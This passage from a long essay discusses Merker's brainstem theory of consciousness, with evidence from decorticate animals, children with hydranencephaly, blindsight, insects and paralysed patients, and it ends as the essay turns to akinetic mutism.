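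The first figure in the 2013 paper shows what the estimate would contain. Merker puts an observer's head in the middle of a circular panorama of Cardiff Castle, which stands for the physical surroundings. Inside the head he draws the brain's version of the panorama. The sector in colour is what the observer currently sees. The rest, covered in dots, represents the surroundings out of view, which are present to vision only tacitly, as places the observer could see by turning their gaze.

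When the observer turns, the tacit surroundings have to shift the other way inside the model by the same angle to stay locked to the castle. This is the sum from the example of the lamp and the door, rearranged:

direction from the head = direction in the surroundings − direction of the head

Suppose you can see 60° to either side, and a tower stands 150° to your right, behind you. After you turn 40° to the right, the tower is at 150° − 40° = 110°, still out of sight. Once you have turned 100° in total, it is at 50°, and you can see it. If your brain had not updated its record of the tower's position as you turned, it would still place the tower at 150° when you could see it at 50°.

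Merker thinks the pulvinar could get the information for this correction from the colliculus and from the parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps to represent space. The visible sector needs no such shift, because it is always whatever lies in front of the eyes. So in Merker's scheme, a world that stays still depends on both the picture in view and how the brain keeps track of what it can't currently see.

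### The colliculus as a comparator of bids

In the 2013 account, the colliculus selects where the animal turns next. In cats, more than 40 structures beneath the cortex and over 25 cortical areas send fibres to it. Merker describes these inputs as bids for a place. A sudden flash is a bid for the place where it happened, and a plan to pick up a cup is a bid for the cup's location. Continuing to look at the same thing is also a bid. Each bid reflects how conspicuous something is and how relevant it is to the animal's current needs and situation. The bids compete with or reinforce one another until one place prevails, and gaze or attention goes there.

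The winning place can differ from the location of the stimulus. When Merker moved a large dark shape silently over hamsters, they turned at once to one of two familiar escape routes and scrambled to safety, without first looking at the shape. They no longer did this after he cut the fibres running down from the colliculus. The escape therefore needs the colliculus's output, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the decision the colliculus itself makes.

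Merker sees two advantages in having a separate comparator. First, it receives signals directly from the senses as well as the cortex's finished output, so a looming shape can interrupt a plan at the last moment. Second, it is compact, and its short connections let it settle a competition faster than distant cortical areas could by exchanging signals. An animal without a colliculus could still turn, since the cortex has other routes to the eye and neck muscles, but Merker predicts that it would weigh fewer considerations when choosing where to turn.

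The comparator also covers the unseen part of the surroundings. When researchers stimulate points further back in the colliculus, an animal free to move turns its gaze further, using its head as well as its eyes. The colliculus can also direct attention without movement. You can attend to the back of your head while keeping still, and Merker thinks the colliculus supplies the directions for this.

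### How the two exchange signals

The deep layers of the colliculus send fibres directly to the dorsal pulvinar. Merker argues that these layers are the first place in the brain to settle where the eyes will move next, so they can send the result upwards before the movement begins. They send a pointer, which gives a direction but doesn't describe what lies there. Other fibres carry the pointers through the thalamus to the gaze areas of the cortex and basal ganglia, which can then prepare for the shift.

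Signals return to the colliculus less directly. The pulvinar exchanges signals with the cortex, which sends fibres down to the colliculus. Another route runs from the thalamus and cortex through the basal ganglia and then the substantia nigra to the colliculus. The estimate can therefore influence the next choice of target, and that choice contributes to the next estimate.

The pointers also explain how the estimate gets its viewpoint. Each pointer specifies a direction from the same origin, which stays fixed as the directions change. Because the cortex constantly infers the stable facts behind its changing signals, it comes to reflect this origin.

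Experiments locate the ego-centre behind the bridge of the nose in a similar way. A person looks at several places in turn and lines up pins along each line of sight. The lines, extended backwards, cross at the ego-centre, which for Merker himself was 4 to 5 centimetres behind the bridge. In his account, the pulvinar's estimate takes on this origin through its input from the cortex, with help from the colliculus.

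This reverses what he said in 2012. The colliculus is now the anatomical base of the viewpoint and contains the decision mechanism, and it lies outside the structure that holds the contents of experience. Merker thinks this fits well with the facts that we never find the viewpoint among the things we experience and that we have no conscious access to the split-second decisions that move our eyes. This fit is a weak test of the theory, since most brain activity is unconscious and any account that puts experience in one structure will leave most of the brain outside it.

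### Passive frame theory

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella separates experience from choice more completely. In his passive frame theory, the conscious field is everything a person is aware of at a given moment, including percepts, urges and memories. Graziano and Morsella (2020), in *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness*, explain that the field has no reasoning or memory of its own. Unconscious systems that control the skeletal muscles use it to select actions. Graziano and Morsella compare the field to a car window, which is essential for the driver even though it does nothing.

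Someone carrying a hot dish, for instance, feels an urge to drop it. The urge is in the field along with everything else the person is aware of, so the response can take the whole situation into account, and the person holds on. In anarchic hand syndrome, by contrast, a patient's hand may unbutton a sleeve or grab something that belongs to another person. These movements are skilled but ignore the context. The theory attributes them to the field failing to influence the action. *Insuppressible cognitions in the reflexive imagery task* describes the contents of the field as advice about possible actions rather than programs that trigger actions directly.

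In Morsella's theory, communication runs in one direction. *The reflexive imagery task*, which discusses experiments on involuntary thoughts, explains that only unconscious action systems sample the contents of the conscious field, and that these contents carry no information about what the person is currently doing. Merker's selector, by contrast, sends its decisions back to the structure that holds the estimate. It would therefore be easier in Morsella's theory than in Merker's to separate the conscious field from the systems that choose actions.

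The evidence for the theory is limited. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of how researchers measure consciousness, judges its empirical support to be mainly taxonomic, or largely a matter of sorting cases into kinds. The review also says that the basal ganglia can choose between competing actions without conscious access. If so, a selector is not enough to make a system conscious, though consciousness may still require one.

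Dux (2016), in *Getting back from the basics*, asks how such a passive account can accommodate evidence that people must attend to something to see it consciously. Selection would then happen both before experience, to determine what enters the field, and after it, to determine what to do, though the field itself may still select no action. Graziano and Morsella include both kinds of selection when they combine passive frame theory with Graziano's theory of attention.

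In their 2016 reply to commentators, *Passive frame theory*, Morsella and his colleagues call consciousness "passive albeit essential" and write that without it there would be no adaptive action of the skeletal muscles. This makes action depend on the conscious field, but it doesn't follow that the field depends on action. But Graziano and Morsella also say that selecting actions in space requires a first-person perspective, citing Merker's 2013 paper. They therefore explain the layout of the field by its use in selecting actions, even though the field does none of the selecting.

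### Could the estimate exist without the selector?

Merker's 2013 account makes a conscious world without a selector easier to conceive. In the 2012 version, removing the decision mechanism would have meant removing part of the ego-centre. In the 2013 version, one can imagine a brain that loses its colliculus but keeps its pulvinar. The cortex would still supply evidence, and the pulvinar would still have the wiring to reconcile it. Reconciling evidence about where the cup is does not require reaching for it.

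The nearest real cases don't settle the matter. The neurologist Derek Denny-Brown reported in 1962 on five macaques with damage centred on the colliculus. They made no sounds and spent long periods "staring aimlessly into space". This could mean that they had lost their experience of the world, or that they still had it but nothing in it drew their gaze. Merker attributes the vacant stare of such animals to how little they orient, and suspects that the most severe symptoms came from damage to the tissue beneath the colliculus. His predictions about animals without a colliculus concern how they orient, not what they experience. These animals also keep other means of choosing, so they don't lack a selector entirely.

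A defender of Merker can reply that the estimate still serves a selector. It arranges the world around a point in the head so that a position is easy to convert into a turn of the gaze. It has to be ready before the next gaze shift, and it receives a new pointer each time the colliculus settles on a target. In the brain as a whole, the global best estimate also covers the animal's motives and movements, although Merker proposes the pulvinar only for the sensory part. The pulvinar and the colliculus are then separate parts of one system, like the eye and the visual cortex. An adult who lost the colliculus might keep a world with a viewpoint, but the cortex would have learned that viewpoint from years of gaze shifts, which a brain that had never had a source of pointers could not do.

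This reply convincingly explains how the viewpoint arises in animals. It requires that something select the gaze shifts, but it doesn't show that the selector has to belong to the same system as the estimate. To recover the origin, the cortex needs a stream of directions that share an origin, and they would still share it if they came from outside the brain. Merker had no reason to consider that case, since every animal he discusses has its own colliculus or something like it.

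## Decorticate mammals, children without a cortex, and insects

If Merker is right about the upper brainstem, an animal could lose its cortex and still have experiences, though much poorer ones. He supports this with studies of brain-damaged animals and observations of children born without most of the cortex. Other researchers have since extended his argument to insects. These cases bear on whether the upper brainstem can support a simulated world and whether a creature could have such a world without choosing its own actions.

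### A second injury that undoes the first

In experiments published in 1966, James Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere in cats. Each side of the brain deals mainly with the opposite half of space, so a cat that lost these areas on the right ignored everything on its left. Without further surgery, the loss was permanent. But Merker recounts that when Sprague also removed the left superior colliculus, the cat began turning towards things on its left again. A small cut through the fibres joining the two colliculi had the same effect.

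The first operation leaves the right colliculus undamaged but removes its usual input from the cortex. The substantia nigra continues to inhibit it, partly through fibres that cross from the other side of the brain. Without the cortical input, this inhibition could be enough to stop the colliculus from responding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the colliculus turns the cat's head whenever its total input is above 2. It receives 4 from the eyes, 5 from the cortex and −5 from the substantia nigra, which makes 4. Without the cortex the total is −1, and the cat doesn't respond. If the second operation removes 4 units of inhibition, the total rises to 3 and the cat turns its head.

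The cat recovers only the ability to notice where something is moving and go towards it, and still can't tell visual patterns apart. Researchers have found related effects by cooling parts of a cat's brain to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area of cortex on one side makes the cat neglect the opposite half of space, and also cooling the colliculus on the other side of the brain ends the neglect. Merker also cites a human patient whose neglect, caused by damage to the frontal cortex, improved after damage to the midbrain.

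These recoveries support Merker's point about the vegetative state, that cortical injury can also disable brainstem structures. They weaken any argument that infers the seat of consciousness directly from the effects of cortical damage. But they don't establish that the cat sees anything once it starts turning again. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt made this objection in a commentary published with Merker's paper, and Doesburg and Ward (2007) compared the cat's recovered responses to blindsight.

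### Blindsight

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. But when asked to guess, they can often say whether a light appeared there, or reach for an object they deny seeing. The neurobiologist John Schlag pointed out that the colliculus is intact in these patients, so they should see something if it could support conscious vision by itself.

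Watkins and Rees cited brain imaging studies in which moving stimuli activated the colliculus even though they appeared in the patient's blind field. In another study, activity in the colliculus varied with the emotional expression of faces the patient couldn't consciously see. Watkins and Rees concluded that an active colliculus is not enough for awareness, at least after damage to the primary visual cortex.

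Merker replied with the case of GY, a patient who features in a disproportionate share of blindsight research. For years GY said that he was aware of "something" in his blind field, but that it wasn't like seeing. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth then showed him artificial visual displays in his good field, and he found one that matched this "something". Merker suggests that GY may have taken "seeing" to mean seeing solid objects, and so denied having a simpler visual experience. The display he matched resembled the very simple visual world that Merker attributes to early vertebrates.

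This is a good reason to be careful with patients' reports, and it undermines the claim that blindsight is always free of visual experience. But GY still had most of his cortex, and signals from the eyes can reach other visual areas without passing through the damaged primary visual cortex. His case suggests that a person can have some visual experience without that area intact, but it doesn't show whether the midbrain or the remaining cortex produces the experience.

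### Stimulating and silencing the colliculus

James Cavanaugh and Robert Wurtz took a more direct approach in 2004, interfering with the colliculus in monkeys that otherwise saw normally. Merker cites their experiment on change blindness, the failure to notice visual changes, as evidence for a simulated world. The monkeys watched patches of moving dots. After the screen went blank for a moment, the dots in one patch might be moving in a new direction. The monkeys detected more of these changes, and responded faster, when the researchers weakly stimulated the part of the colliculus corresponding to that patch. Giving the monkeys a visual cue for where to attend had a similar benefit.

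The similarity to the cue supports Krauzlis's caution that such experiments concern attention. The result fits Merker's theory, but it fits equally well with the view that the midbrain directs the cortex's attention and the cortex produces the experience.

Silencing the colliculus has the opposite effect on choice. In an experiment that Krauzlis describes, monkeys searched for a target among distractors. When the researchers inactivated the part of the colliculus that represented the target's location, the monkeys often looked at a distractor instead. More recent work implicates the colliculus in decisions that have little to do with where to look. In *Primate superior colliculus is causally engaged in abstract higher-order cognition* (2024), Barbara Peysakhovich and colleagues trained monkeys to sort visual stimuli into learned categories, in a task that didn't require eye movements. Cells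 in the colliculus distinguished the categories more strongly than cells in the parietal cortex did, and inactivating the colliculus made the monkeys' decisions much worse.

This supports Merker's view that a structure beneath the cortex can play a high-level role in control. But although the monkeys' choices got worse, nobody measured whether their experience did. Collerton and Perry noted that lesions of the colliculus generally impair orienting rather than consciousness, and argued that Merker needed to show profound effects on consciousness. Watkins and Rees added that people can remain aware after damage to the colliculus on both sides.

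They also observed that people can see stimuli that affect only short-wavelength cones, which send no direct signals to the colliculus, and that electrically stimulating the visual cortex can make a person see something. These points are weaker, because in both cases the cortex could pass signals down to the colliculus.

Merker predicted that an animal without a colliculus would still choose, but less well. This fits the behaviour of monkeys with collicular lesions, which can look at a target but make a smaller variety of eye movements and are unusually hard to distract. The prediction is less helpful for understanding their experience, because if the colliculus holds the basic simulated world, as Merker proposed in 2007, damage to it should change what they experience as well as how they choose. His 2013 account avoids this problem by placing the experienced world in the pulvinar, but this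 makes the colliculus less relevant to whether an animal is conscious.

### Mammals without a cortex

Merker's best evidence about behaviour comes from animals whose cortex has been removed. He relies mainly on Ian Whishaw's studies of rats. Once the rats recover from surgery, a casual observer wouldn't notice anything wrong with them. They climb, swim, groom, play, defend themselves and sleep in normal postures. They can mate with a normal partner, though they leave out some parts of the sequence and perform others abnormally. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise their own pups. Rats without a cortex also do as well as other rats on several learning tests.

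Cats that lose the cortex in infancy show much of the same behaviour. They use sight and touch to find their way around, and can learn to use a visual signal to choose which arm of a T-shaped maze to enter.

In an informal experiment, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gave each of 16 students two adult rats, one of which had lost its neocortex (the six-layered part of the cortex) at three days old. After two hours of observation, 12 students mistook the operated rat for the normal one. Panksepp thought this was because the operated rats were livelier and more engaged with their surroundings, while the intact rats were timid. If all the students had been guessing, 12 or more would have been wrong about 4% of the time, and a result this lopsided in either direction would have occurred about 8% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the operated rats seem more normal than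 intact ones, but it suggests that they don't look obviously impaired.

Decorticate mammals still choose. A rat that plays, eats and defends itself is ranking needs and directing actions at targets, and it must be doing so with the rest of its brain. Merker adds that electrical stimulation of the midbrain and the region in front of it tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviour, such as exploring or fleeing, while stimulation further forward or back tends to produce fragments of behaviour.

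But "without a cortex" can refer to different amounts of tissue loss. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman asked how much of the older cortex, which has three layers and includes the hippocampus, these animals had kept. He thought this tissue, which helps an animal keep track of where it is and what it has been doing, might keep its behaviour coherent. He described visiting a laboratory whose animals had lost all their cortex and the striatum, leaving little of the forebrain except the hypothalamus. They no longer did anything that looked intentional.

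Freeman's question is a good one, but his comparison can't settle it. When an animal has lost both the older cortex and the striatum, we can't tell which loss matters, because the striatum is the main input to the basal ganglia, which Merker also considers important for selecting actions. Merker accepts that some of the surviving behaviour depends on the basal ganglia and other parts of the forebrain, so the midbrain alone doesn't account for everything a decorticate rat does.

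### Pain in people who can describe it

Unlike rats, people can say what they feel, and the pain researcher Marshall Devor used their reports to argue that pain may arise beneath the cortex. When surgeons stimulate the cortical areas for vision, hearing or touch, awake patients readily report sights, sounds or touches, but almost never pain. Epileptic seizures usually don't hurt either, although they often spread through cortical areas that are active when a person is in pain. However, stimulating certain places in the thalamus and brainstem easily causes pain.

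Damage follows the same pattern. A large injury to the visual cortex makes a person blind in the ordinary sense, but no known injury to the cortex makes a person unable to feel pain. A stroke in the cortex can even cause chronic pain. Pain might still require precise activity in several cortical areas at once, which an electrode or a seizure wouldn't reproduce. Devor answers that such a delicate pattern should be easy to disrupt, so damage to any of those areas should abolish pain.

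One possible exception is a study in which electrodes in the insula, an area of cortex folded deep inside each hemisphere, caused pain in a few epileptic patients. Devor suspected that the current had reached nearby pain-sensitive membranes and blood vessels. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a patient whose insula had been completely destroyed on both sides by an infection. The patient could still answer questions about having a self, and even joked about a brain transplant. This is evidence against the theory that our feeling of existing arises in the insula, but, as the paper acknowledges, not evidence about the rest of the cortex.

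All these people still had much of their cortex, which is why they could talk about their experience. Devor's evidence makes it more plausible that the brainstem and thalamus generate some feelings, but someone with no cortex couldn't confirm it.

### Children with hydranencephaly

In hydranencephaly, a child is born with most of the cerebral hemispheres missing, often because of a stroke before birth. Fluid fills the space where they would be, and the skull has a normal shape. The brainstem is usually intact, and a newborn may seem healthy enough that doctors miss the condition for several months. Many children die young, but with good care some live for years or decades.

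Doctors have routinely classified children without a cortex as being in a vegetative state. Alan Shewmon and colleagues challenged this in 1999 with reports on four children, aged 5 to 17, who had little or no cortex. The children could distinguish familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones, responded socially, had favourite music, and learned associations. Shewmon and colleagues judged all four to be conscious. They suggested that the vegetative label could be self-fulfilling, since carers who expect no response may give a child little to respond to.

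To learn more from the families, Merker joined an online support group in 2003 and read more than 26,000 of its messages, saving about 1,200 that had useful information about a child. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, partly at Disney World, and recorded four hours of video. The children were 10 months to 5 years old.

Merker saw the children smile, laugh, fuss and cry in ways that suited what was happening. A familiar adult could build up a game until a child went from smiling to giggling to great excitement. The children responded differently to familiar voices than to unfamiliar ones, and preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. Some, despite severe physical disabilities, kicked at trinkets hanging in a frame to make a noise, or pressed a switch to start a favourite toy, and showed pleasure when it worked.

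Merker followed this up in *Consciousness without cortex*, a survey of caregivers he published in 2014 with Barb Aleman, the founder of the support group. A survey can cover many more children than one visitor could meet, and parents see behaviour that a child may never show in a clinic. But parents have strong reasons to find meaning in what their child does, and families who join a support group may not be typical. The best test would be whether observers who didn't know which person or toy was familiar could tell from the child's reactions alone.

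Later arguments often return to the same few observations. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, for example, quotes Merker's account of the children at length. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* discusses an argument by a researcher named Smith that these children have experiences but can't use them in thought as other people do. Smith's evidence is that they respond differently to their main caregiver than to strangers. The paper calls this a "cold case" because other researchers have paid it little attention.

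The same paper describes the children as unable to move. If that were so, they would be an important case here, because they might have a simulated world and no way to act in it. Merker's observations count against that description. The children's movements are limited, but a child who kicks to hear a noise has something to aim at, an action to perform and a reason to do it.

#### Could the remaining cortex explain it?

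Hydranencephaly seldom removes the cortex completely. Parts of the visual cortex often survive, along with strips near the midline and at the base of the temporal lobes. Watkins and Rees objected that nobody had measured how much cortex the children Merker met had left, so nobody could credit their behaviour to the midbrain alone. Collerton and Perry suggested testing whether children with more remaining cortex seem more conscious. If they don't, it would be much harder to argue that the remaining cortex is responsible for their behaviour.

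Merker gives two reasons to doubt that surviving cortex explains the children's abilities. First, the surviving tissue may not work, since it can be scarred or cut off from the thalamus. Second, visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children generally hear well and often see poorly. The state of the lower pathways explains this better, because the hearing pathways in the brainstem are intact, while the condition often damages the optic nerves.

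This is a strong argument that leftover auditory cortex doesn't explain how the children respond to voices, but some other remnant might still let them *experience* the voices. Merker also cites a girl with no such remnants, whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. When Gamper examined her brain after her death, he found no nerve tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus had not been functional. She had smiled in a recognisably human way. The smile must have come from her brainstem, but a smile is only a movement, and people dispute what hers expressed.

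#### Could they behave this way without experiencing anything?

In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) argues that Merker confused being awake with having experiences. Coenen holds that the midbrain keeps us awake, but that experience needs the thalamus and cortex. If these children do experience something, he thinks parts of their thalamus and cortex must still be working.

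Merker answered that he had never used "awake" to mean "conscious". When a patient can't speak, doctors use the patient's responses as a rough sign of awareness, and Merker was applying the same standard to the children. He noted that when specialists re-examine patients diagnosed as vegetative, they more often find that a conscious patient was missed than the reverse. But the standard was developed for patients who once had a normal brain and could have told us about their experience. Extending it to children who never had a cortex assumes that their responses are also a sign of awareness.

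Doesburg and Ward thought that Merker's signs of consciousness led to contradictions. A box jellyfish hunts, mates and avoids obstacles, yet Merker denies that it is conscious. If it can do all that without experience, perhaps children without a cortex can also behave as they do without experience. Merker replied that behaviour alone can never settle whether a creature is conscious. He said that depends on whether it has a working neural mechanism of consciousness, which the children have in their brainstem and the jellyfish lacks.

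This makes his view consistent, but it limits what the children's behaviour can show. If we must know the mechanism before we can interpret the behaviour, we can't also use the behaviour as evidence that we have found the right mechanism. The behaviour is then evidence that the selection triangle works without most of the cortex, but only someone who already finds Merker's account of consciousness plausible can take it as evidence that the children are conscious.

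The most suggestive sign of consciousness in these children is that they have absence seizures, like those that Penfield and Jasper studied, which Merker didn't have to interpret as purposeful behavior. One parent described a child having one as "off talking with the angels". Because such seizures interrupt consciousness in other people, Merker takes them as weighty evidence that the children are otherwise conscious. Robert Glassman, a psychologist, suggested that the seizures may just reduce arousal, which would make a child unresponsive whether or not the child had been experiencing anything before. Gualtiero Piccinini proposed looking for something like REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams. This evidence would also be indirect, but it wouldn't depend on how a child responds to other people.

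Some parents of children without a cortex told Merker that when they asked for pain relief for their child during an invasive procedure, medical staff were surprised. Even someone who doesn't accept his theory can think that the possibility of pain is reason enough to give pain relief.

### Insects

Merker's 2007 paper contrasted insects with vertebrates. Most of an insect's motor neurons sit in ganglia, clusters of nerve cells spaced along its body, and he described the insect brain as little more than the foremost ganglion. An ant's body can survive for some time without its brain, whereas a vertebrate that loses its brain dies within seconds. When stimulated in the right way, the ant's body still carries out many complex behaviours competently, though they are no longer related to its wider surroundings.

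In their 2016 paper *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein used Merker's theory to reach a different view of insects. They accepted that the vertebrate midbrain supports experience by simulating the moving animal in space, from the animal's own perspective. They argued that structures in the insect brain do the same job, so insects have experiences too.

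They compared structures by function, since an insect has nothing that looks like a colliculus. The central complex, in the middle of the insect brain, tracks which way the animal is facing and helps steer it. The mushroom bodies, a pair of structures above it, combine information from different senses and are important for learning what to approach or avoid. Together with the areas that process sensory information and prepare movements, these structures form a system that relates an insect's surroundings to its position, its needs and what it might do.

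In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a ring-shaped part of a fly's central complex while the fly walked on a ball, surrounded by a display that rotated as it turned. A patch of activity moved around the ring like a compass needle, and it kept tracking the fly's turns in darkness. This activity represents the fly's heading, the quantity that kept the lamp and the door in place in the earlier example. But a fly could track its heading without simulating the world around it, so the recording is only partial support for a simulation like Merker's.

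The headless ant is less of a problem for Barron and Klein than it first appears. Vertebrates also have circuits in the spinal cord that can produce movements such as stepping. Barron and Klein's argument depends on whether the brain decides when and where to use such circuits. An ant without a brain no longer responds to its wider surroundings, which suggests that the brain normally makes those decisions.

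#### Why nematodes and jellyfish don't qualify

Barron and Klein's argument doesn't extend to every animal with nerves. A hungry nematode, a tiny worm, moves around more and spreads out, but unlike a hungry ant or bee, it doesn't head for a place where it found food before. To do that, an insect must relate its present position to a place it can't currently sense and give that place priority because of what it needs. Box jellyfish have good eyes, but their nervous system is decentralised, so different signals can adjust different muscles without being combined in a single model of where the animal is.

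Barron and Klein don't require a brain to have a cortex, a colliculus or any other particular part. It must combine information from the senses with information about the animal's own movement, in one model centred on the animal, and use that model to control what the whole animal does. This is close to Merker's remark that the format matters and the medium doesn't, and it is ambiguous in the same way about whether the model has to control behaviour. Barron and Klein call the integrated, self-centred representation sufficient for experience, but they identify it in insects by its use in controlling behaviour, and they explain its evolution by the problems of moving and navigating.

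Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, had already argued for comparing functions rather than anatomy, and suggested that birds and perhaps octopuses are conscious. But he thought consciousness requires a different function, namely complex, dynamic exchanges like those between the mammalian thalamus and cortex. Comparing functions therefore doesn't automatically favour insects, because the result depends on which function is considered important.

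Jumping spiders aren't insects, but their brains are similarly small. Emmanuel Gilissen's commentary on Merker describes *Portia*, a jumping spider about a centimetre long that hunts other spiders. It can reach its prey by a detour that first leads away from the prey and makes the spider lose sight of it. Lions make similar detours, but *Portia*'s eyes have only thousands of light-sensitive cells, compared with more than 150 million in a human retina. *Portia* solves such problems more slowly than a cat, and its limits become clear in unfamiliar laboratory tasks. Its detours suggest that it retains something about prey it can't see, though not necessarily as part of a complete simulated world.

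Brian Key, Robert Arlinghaus and Howard Browman rejected Barron and Klein's starting point, that the vertebrate midbrain produces experience. If it doesn't, an insect brain's resemblance to it isn't evidence that insects have experience. The biologist Shelley Adamo asked, in the title of another reply, whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or redefined it. Both objections apply equally to Merker. The insect argument is subject to the same uncertainty as the cases of rats and children without a cortex, and to the further uncertainty of whether the insect structures do the same job as the midbrain.

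#### Animals that come close to separating the two

The ant without a brain can still perform many of its actions, but it has lost its connection with the world beyond its body. Its behaviour is organised without a simulated world to guide it, and neither Merker nor Barron and Klein would expect it to experience anything.

A cockroach stung by a jewel wasp looks more like the opposite case. The wasp injects venom into the cockroach's brain, including the central complex. Afterwards the cockroach can still walk but seldom starts without prompting, and the wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow. The venom may have damaged the cockroach's simulated world as well as its ability to choose, since the central complex is part of what Barron and Klein think produces that world.

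A rat without a cortex chooses when to eat and whom to play with, and a child with hydranencephaly kicks to hear a sound. If Merker is right that they have a simulated world, they use it to decide what to do. They may be conscious because of how that world is arranged, or only because they also use it to choose actions, and we can't tell which from their behaviour.

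## Paralysed people and Strawson's Weather Watchers: perceiving without acting

Rats without a cortex and children with hydranencephaly still choose what to do, so we can't learn from them whether experience would survive if the choosing stopped. People who are awake but don't act are a better test, though they can fail to act for different reasons. A paralysed person may decide to raise an arm but be unable to move it. Another person may be able to raise the arm but never decide to. We can also imagine a creature that never had the capacity to choose a movement.

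### Awake and unable to move

On 10 January 1946, a doctor named Scott Smith had his colleagues paralyse him with d-tubocurarine, a purified extract of the arrow poison curare. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, the notes to a podcast episode, explains that Smith was uncomfortable with the idea of paralysing patients for procedures without sedating them. His colleagues recorded the electrical activity of his brain to confirm that he was awake. Smith and his colleagues reported in 1947 that he had stayed conscious throughout, even when he could neither move nor breathe unaided. Afterwards he accurately described what had happened around him.

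Curare blocks the signal from nerve to muscle. Smith's brain could still prepare movements and send commands, but the commands had no effect. One volunteer is enough to show that experience doesn't depend on the muscles responding.

A command that has no effect on the muscles can still affect what a person sees. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described patients with a paralysed eye muscle who tried to look towards the weak side and saw the scene jump that way. The sum is like the earlier one for the lamp and the door, but with the eye turning instead of the head:

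direction seen = direction from the eye + direction the brain has told the eye to point

Suppose a lamp is straight ahead and the brain commands the eye to turn 20° to the right. If the eye turns, the two changes cancel, as they did for the head, and the lamp seems to stay where it was. If the eye can't turn, the sum is 0° + 20° = 20°, and the lamp seems to jump to the right. So the brain can use a command to update the experienced world even when no movement follows. This fits Merker's definition, which includes premotor output rather than movement.

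Locked-in syndrome can leave a person in a state like Smith's for years. It usually follows a stroke in the pons, the part of the brainstem just below the midbrain, which cuts the fibres down to the muscles. The colliculus and everything above it usually survive, and most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this condition, by blinking his left eye when an assistant reading out the alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

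Some brain-injured patients can't even blink on request. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months when Adrian Owen and colleagues studied her in 2006. They scanned her brain while asking her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home. Each request produced a distinct pattern of activity, similar to that of healthy volunteers. Doctors use the term cognitive motor dissociation for patients who follow commands in thought but show no visible response.

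To find out how common it is, researchers at six centres tested 353 adults with disorders of consciousness, using functional MRI, EEG (electrical recording from the scalp) or both. They reported the results in 2024 in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) did respond in their recorded brain activity. Some of the 241 had seemed partly aware. They were in a minimally conscious state, in which a patient may follow things with their eyes but doesn't obey commands.

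The tests also missed many people who could follow commands. *Pandora's Box* notes that only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly obeyed commands (38%) also responded in the recordings. Among the 241 who did not visibly obey, 60 responded. If the tests were equally sensitive in this group and never gave a false positive, about 158 of the 241 (60 ÷ 0.38) were following commands. Nobody knows whether those assumptions hold, and the centres tested the patients available to them, not a random sample. Still, a patient with no response in the recordings may well be conscious.

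### What a paralysed person still chooses

Merker can accept all these cases because his selection triangle covers the choice of targets as well as bodily acts. Smith could listen to one voice and ignore another. Bauby chose each letter. The woman in the scanner had to take part, keep one scene in mind, and then switch to the other. For this reason, *Can she hear me?*, a paper on what such patients may experience, calls such responses "willful modulation of brain activity".

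The scanner test can't find a person who experiences things without choosing, because it detects awareness only in patients who decide to do the task. Someone who heard every word but couldn't decide to do anything would produce the same blank result as someone who heard nothing. All 60 patients could choose, but that doesn't show whether they needed this ability to be conscious.

Few theories say that seeing requires actual movement, though paralysis does count against any that do. Kevin O'Regan, Alva Noë and Erik Myin identify visual experience with a practical grasp of how a scene would change as one explored it. *Knowing What?* describes this grasp as a set of expectations and possibilities for action that show themselves, or would show themselves, in exploring. The view therefore leaves room for paralysed people, who may still expect a lamp to slide left if their head turns right.

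In *Visual experience and motor action* (2001), the philosopher Andy Clark argued that theories like this tie experience too closely to the details of movement. Many philosophers had assumed that conscious vision guides the fine adjustments of our hands and eyes. Clark drew on David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's work with D.F., a patient whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide. She couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, but she turned a card to the correct angle when she posted it through. Clark proposed that conscious vision presents the world in a form suited to selecting actions, using reasons and memories, while other visual processes control the details. On this view, you consciously see which cup is yours and decide to pick it up, but unconscious visual processes shape your grip.

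One patient with a damaged brain is a limited guide to how healthy vision works, but the proposal explains why paralysis leaves experience intact. Smith could no longer use fine control, but he could still use what he perceived to decide what he would do if he were able. The proposal also resembles Merker's idea that consciousness sits between the brain's corrections for movement and the details of carrying out a movement. But Clark has in mind a more thoughtful kind of selection, which a frog may not be capable of. Even if visual experience is for selecting actions, it might continue when there are no actions to select.

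Dreaming also separates experience from movement. During REM sleep the brainstem keeps most muscles slack, though the eyes still move, and dreamers seem to themselves to walk, run and talk. Some people who realise they are dreaming can signal to an experimenter with agreed eye movements. Dreamers lose much of their ability to carry out actions, but often seem to go on choosing them.

### Awake and unable to begin

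People with akinetic mutism come closer than paralysed people to losing the ability to choose actions. They appear awake but do not speak or move. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* defines the condition as an inability to start movements or speech voluntarily, although arousal, sensation and the capacity for movement remain. Akinetic mutism is the most disabling of a group of motivational disorders that also includes apathy.

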